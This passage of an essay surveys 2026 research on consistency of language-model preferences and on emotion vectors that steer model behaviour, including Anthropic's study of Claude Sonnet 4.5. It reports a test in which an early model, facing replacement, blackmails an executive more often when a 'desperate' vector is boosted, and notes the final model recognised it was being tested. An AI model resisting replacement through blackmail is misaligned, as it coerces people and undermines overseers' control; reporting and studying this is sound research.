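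This does not prove that thinking for longer makes a model erratic. A model may think for longer because it is uncertain between several answers, and a long argument may be able to support answers that a short one cannot. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

As the researchers expected, averaging several attempts also reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. But an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file cannot go back and average several attempts.

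Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed about the same or rose slightly, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

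A model can score higher on this measure than another model even though it is less erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so variance is 25% of its error. A larger model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.03. Variance is 60% of the larger model's error, although its answers vary less and its total error is an eighth as large.

The essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* criticises the definition for this reason, pointing out that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. It also argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and that the results cannot support predictions about superintelligence. One of the researchers agreed in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated what the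 results implied for AI safety.

The criticism is right about the definition and about superintelligence, but it doesn't refute the finding that incoherence increases with the length of the task. The essay accepts that the paper could honestly have reported this.

### How these findings fit together

The three main studies varied different things and measured different kinds of consistency.

| What changed | Mazeika and colleagues: cycles | Ajayi and colleagues: passing curves | Hägele and colleagues: variance as a share of error |
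|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Fewer | No consistent trend | Lower on easy questions, flat or slightly higher on hard ones |
| Reasoning, or more of it | Not tested | More in five of six models | Slightly lower in most models |
| Longer task or attempt | Not tested | Not tested | Higher |

Mazeika and colleagues found few cycles partly because many of their 500 events were very different from one another. An imprecise kitchen scale can reliably rank an apple, a melon and a sack of potatoes by weight, but may not show which of two apples is heavier. The rungs of a value ladder are close in value, as the two apples are close in weight. A model can therefore have a stable overall ranking and still choose inconsistently between options it values about equally, as Buchanan and Foster found in their investment task.

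Hägele and colleagues mostly used questions with right answers, so they measured how reliably a model performs a task, not what it prefers. A model could consistently choose to repair a program and still introduce a different bug on each attempt. Its preferences could satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory even if almost all of its error came from variance.

These results give Omohundro some support, since more capable models do seem to have more coherent preferences, and reasoning usually helps. But the coherence is approximate, much as Bales expected, and the evidence for it comes mostly from hypothetical questions, where a model can say it would save one painting without giving anything up. Long tasks with real consequences would better test whether a machine acts on one set of preferences, and the errors in Hägele and colleagues' experiments were least consistent on such tasks.

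### Making a model afraid

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow the four axioms of expected utility theory. Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering followed them more often than models that did not. The researchers then studied how emotion affects this compliance, mostly using Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

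They induced emotion in two ways. One was to put it in the prompt, for example by telling the model it was afraid. The other, called steering, was to add numbers representing the emotion to the model's activations, the values a neural network computes as it processes text. Both methods modestly lowered compliance with the axioms, and stronger emotions lowered it more.

Emotion changed Qwen3-4B's preferences much more than their consistency. Without an induced emotion, the model almost always chose the option worth more on average, so it would take a 10% chance of $100 (worth $10 on average) over a certain $5. It never gambled when the prompt induced fear, and it gambled more when the prompt induced anger, including on gambles worth less than the sure amount. Steering the model towards fear instead of prompting it had a milder effect. The model became more cautious but still took better gambles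 more often than worse ones, as frightened people do.

Fear could have had this effect without making the model irrational. Suppose the utility of x dollars is x^ρ. The gamble is then worth 0.1 × 100^ρ and the sure payment is worth 5^ρ. If ρ is 1, the gamble is worth 10 and the sure payment 5. If fear lowers ρ to 0.5, the gamble is worth 1 and the sure payment about 2.2. An agent with either value of ρ can be ideally rational. Tak and colleagues found that fear did lower ρ, so it partly changed the model's utility function. The modest fall in compliance suggests that fear also disrupted the model's choices somewhat.

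Other induced emotions made the model behave more like people in social situations. Sadness and disgust made it reject more unfair offers, and sadness made it give more away. Other tests produced less human results. Anger tends to make people less supportive of welfare recipients, but steering Qwen3-4B towards anger made it more generous to them.

The models responded more strongly to induced emotion when they used reasoning. Without it, the emotion often affected only the tone of their answers. In the prompted version, the model treated the emotion as part of its instructions. It wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted it to show fear, then worked out what a frightened person would choose. A calm actor could deliberate about fear in the same way, so this version may not be the problem it appears to be for Hoey and MacKinnon, who expect feelings to have less influence when an agent can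 rely on calculation.

Steering is closer to what Hoey and MacKinnon have in mind, because the emotion affected the model's reasoning. The model wrote in a frightened tone and then decided to avoid the risk. If researchers steer a model while it writes a long chain of reasoning, the emotion probably has more chances to influence the answer. If so, longer reasoning will not necessarily correct for the emotion, since the emotion may also shape the reasoning.

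Even without any induced emotion, the reasoning model would sell an object for less than it would pay to buy it, whereas people usually demand more to sell. If it would sell a mug for $4 and buy it for $5, a trader could repeatedly buy the mug from the model and sell it back, making $1 each time. Tak and colleagues suggest that the model's training to be helpful may have taught it not to ask for too much. So an agent can do well on a test of the axioms and still be vulnerable to one of the simplest money pumps if the test doesn't include it.

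### Emotion inside a language model

Tak and colleagues chose which emotions to add. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, looked for emotions that a model already represents in ordinary use. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, with a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, a pattern of activity associated with it.

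The vectors responded to meaning, not just emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken some Tylenol, felt great and wanted help getting more. When the stated dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the vector for "terrified" became more active in the later stages of processing, although the user still sounded happy.

The main difference among the vectors was between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, which accounted for 26% of the variation. The next was between calm and intense ones, which accounted for 15%. These resemble two of Osgood's dimensions, evaluation and activity. This did not surprise the researchers, since a simple analysis of the emotion words might reveal a similar structure. The other 59% of the variation lay outside these two dimensions, so the model represents considerably more about emotion than they capture.

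Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affected behaviour. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. They then strengthened a particular vector while the model read about some of the activities. Strengthening "blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" strengthened and 15% with "hostile" strengthened.

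The vectors also influenced misconduct. In one test, the model played an AI assistant that was about to be replaced or restricted and had discovered that the executive responsible was having an affair. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail him, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it less likely. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final one was so aware of being tested that it did not attempt blackmail. They add that many other processes must contribute to such behaviour.

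Similar effects appear in much smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that adding emotion vectors changed behaviour in the expected direction in all nine models tested, which had at most three billion parameters. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three people who did not know how the researchers had steered a model agreed that its text had become more joyful or angrier as intended. The model still wrote fluently when steered towards joy, but produced garbled profanity when steered towards anger. Some of the harm that artificial emotion does to a model's choices could therefore come from the steering disrupting its processing, rather than from the emotion itself.

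The researchers found no convincing sign that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had moods or any other lasting emotional state. The vectors tracked whichever emotion was most relevant to the current passage. The model can still look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so it could reconstruct an emotion when it became relevant. A BayesAct agent, by contrast, continuously maintains its feelings about itself and others.

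### Inherited from people or useful in themselves?

These representations most likely come from human writing. A model can better predict what an angry customer will write next if it represents the customer's anger. Developers then train the model to act as a helpful assistant, and it draws on what it has learned about people to do so. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the research, says it may be natural for a model trained this way to develop machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

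Two findings support this explanation. Some of the nine small models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants, and steering affected them too. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the representation of the current speaker's emotion was nearly the same whether the speaker was the user, the assistant or a character with an ordinary name. The model seems to have learned one way to represent how a speaker feels, which it also applies when the speaker is the assistant.

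In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the patterns that represent a person's emotions while that person speaks also help determine what the assistant does on its own turn. This makes it harder to separate having affect from modelling it in others. The model uses a different set of patterns for the other speaker's emotions, so it does not simply take on the user's mood. But developers who want a language model to understand desperation may find it hard to keep desperation from affecting its behaviour.

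*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that the effects of steering do not show that a model has emotions of its own. The concept of anger would influence the text whether the model was angry or just predicting what an angry person would write. Better evidence would be an internal structure that followed the system's own history and circumstances, and that human concepts of emotion could not fully explain.

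During a long programming session, Claude Sonnet 4.5's "desperate" vector became active when the model generated text about having used 501,000 tokens, the units of text it processes, and needing to be efficient. The model was responding to a real limit on its work, but it could have learned this response from people's desperate writing about deadlines.

These experiments show that emotion representations influence what current models do, but not that a capable system needs emotion. The influence could be useful or harmful. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the representations may have taken on a useful role in guiding the assistant, but to establish this, someone would have to suppress them and see whether the model became worse at its work. If it became worse only at writing sympathetic letters, that would suggest it needs emotion mainly to imitate people. If it also became worse at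 setting priorities or cooperating with other machines, Hoey and MacKinnon would have much better evidence than they have now. Even then, the result might apply only to machines trained on human writing.
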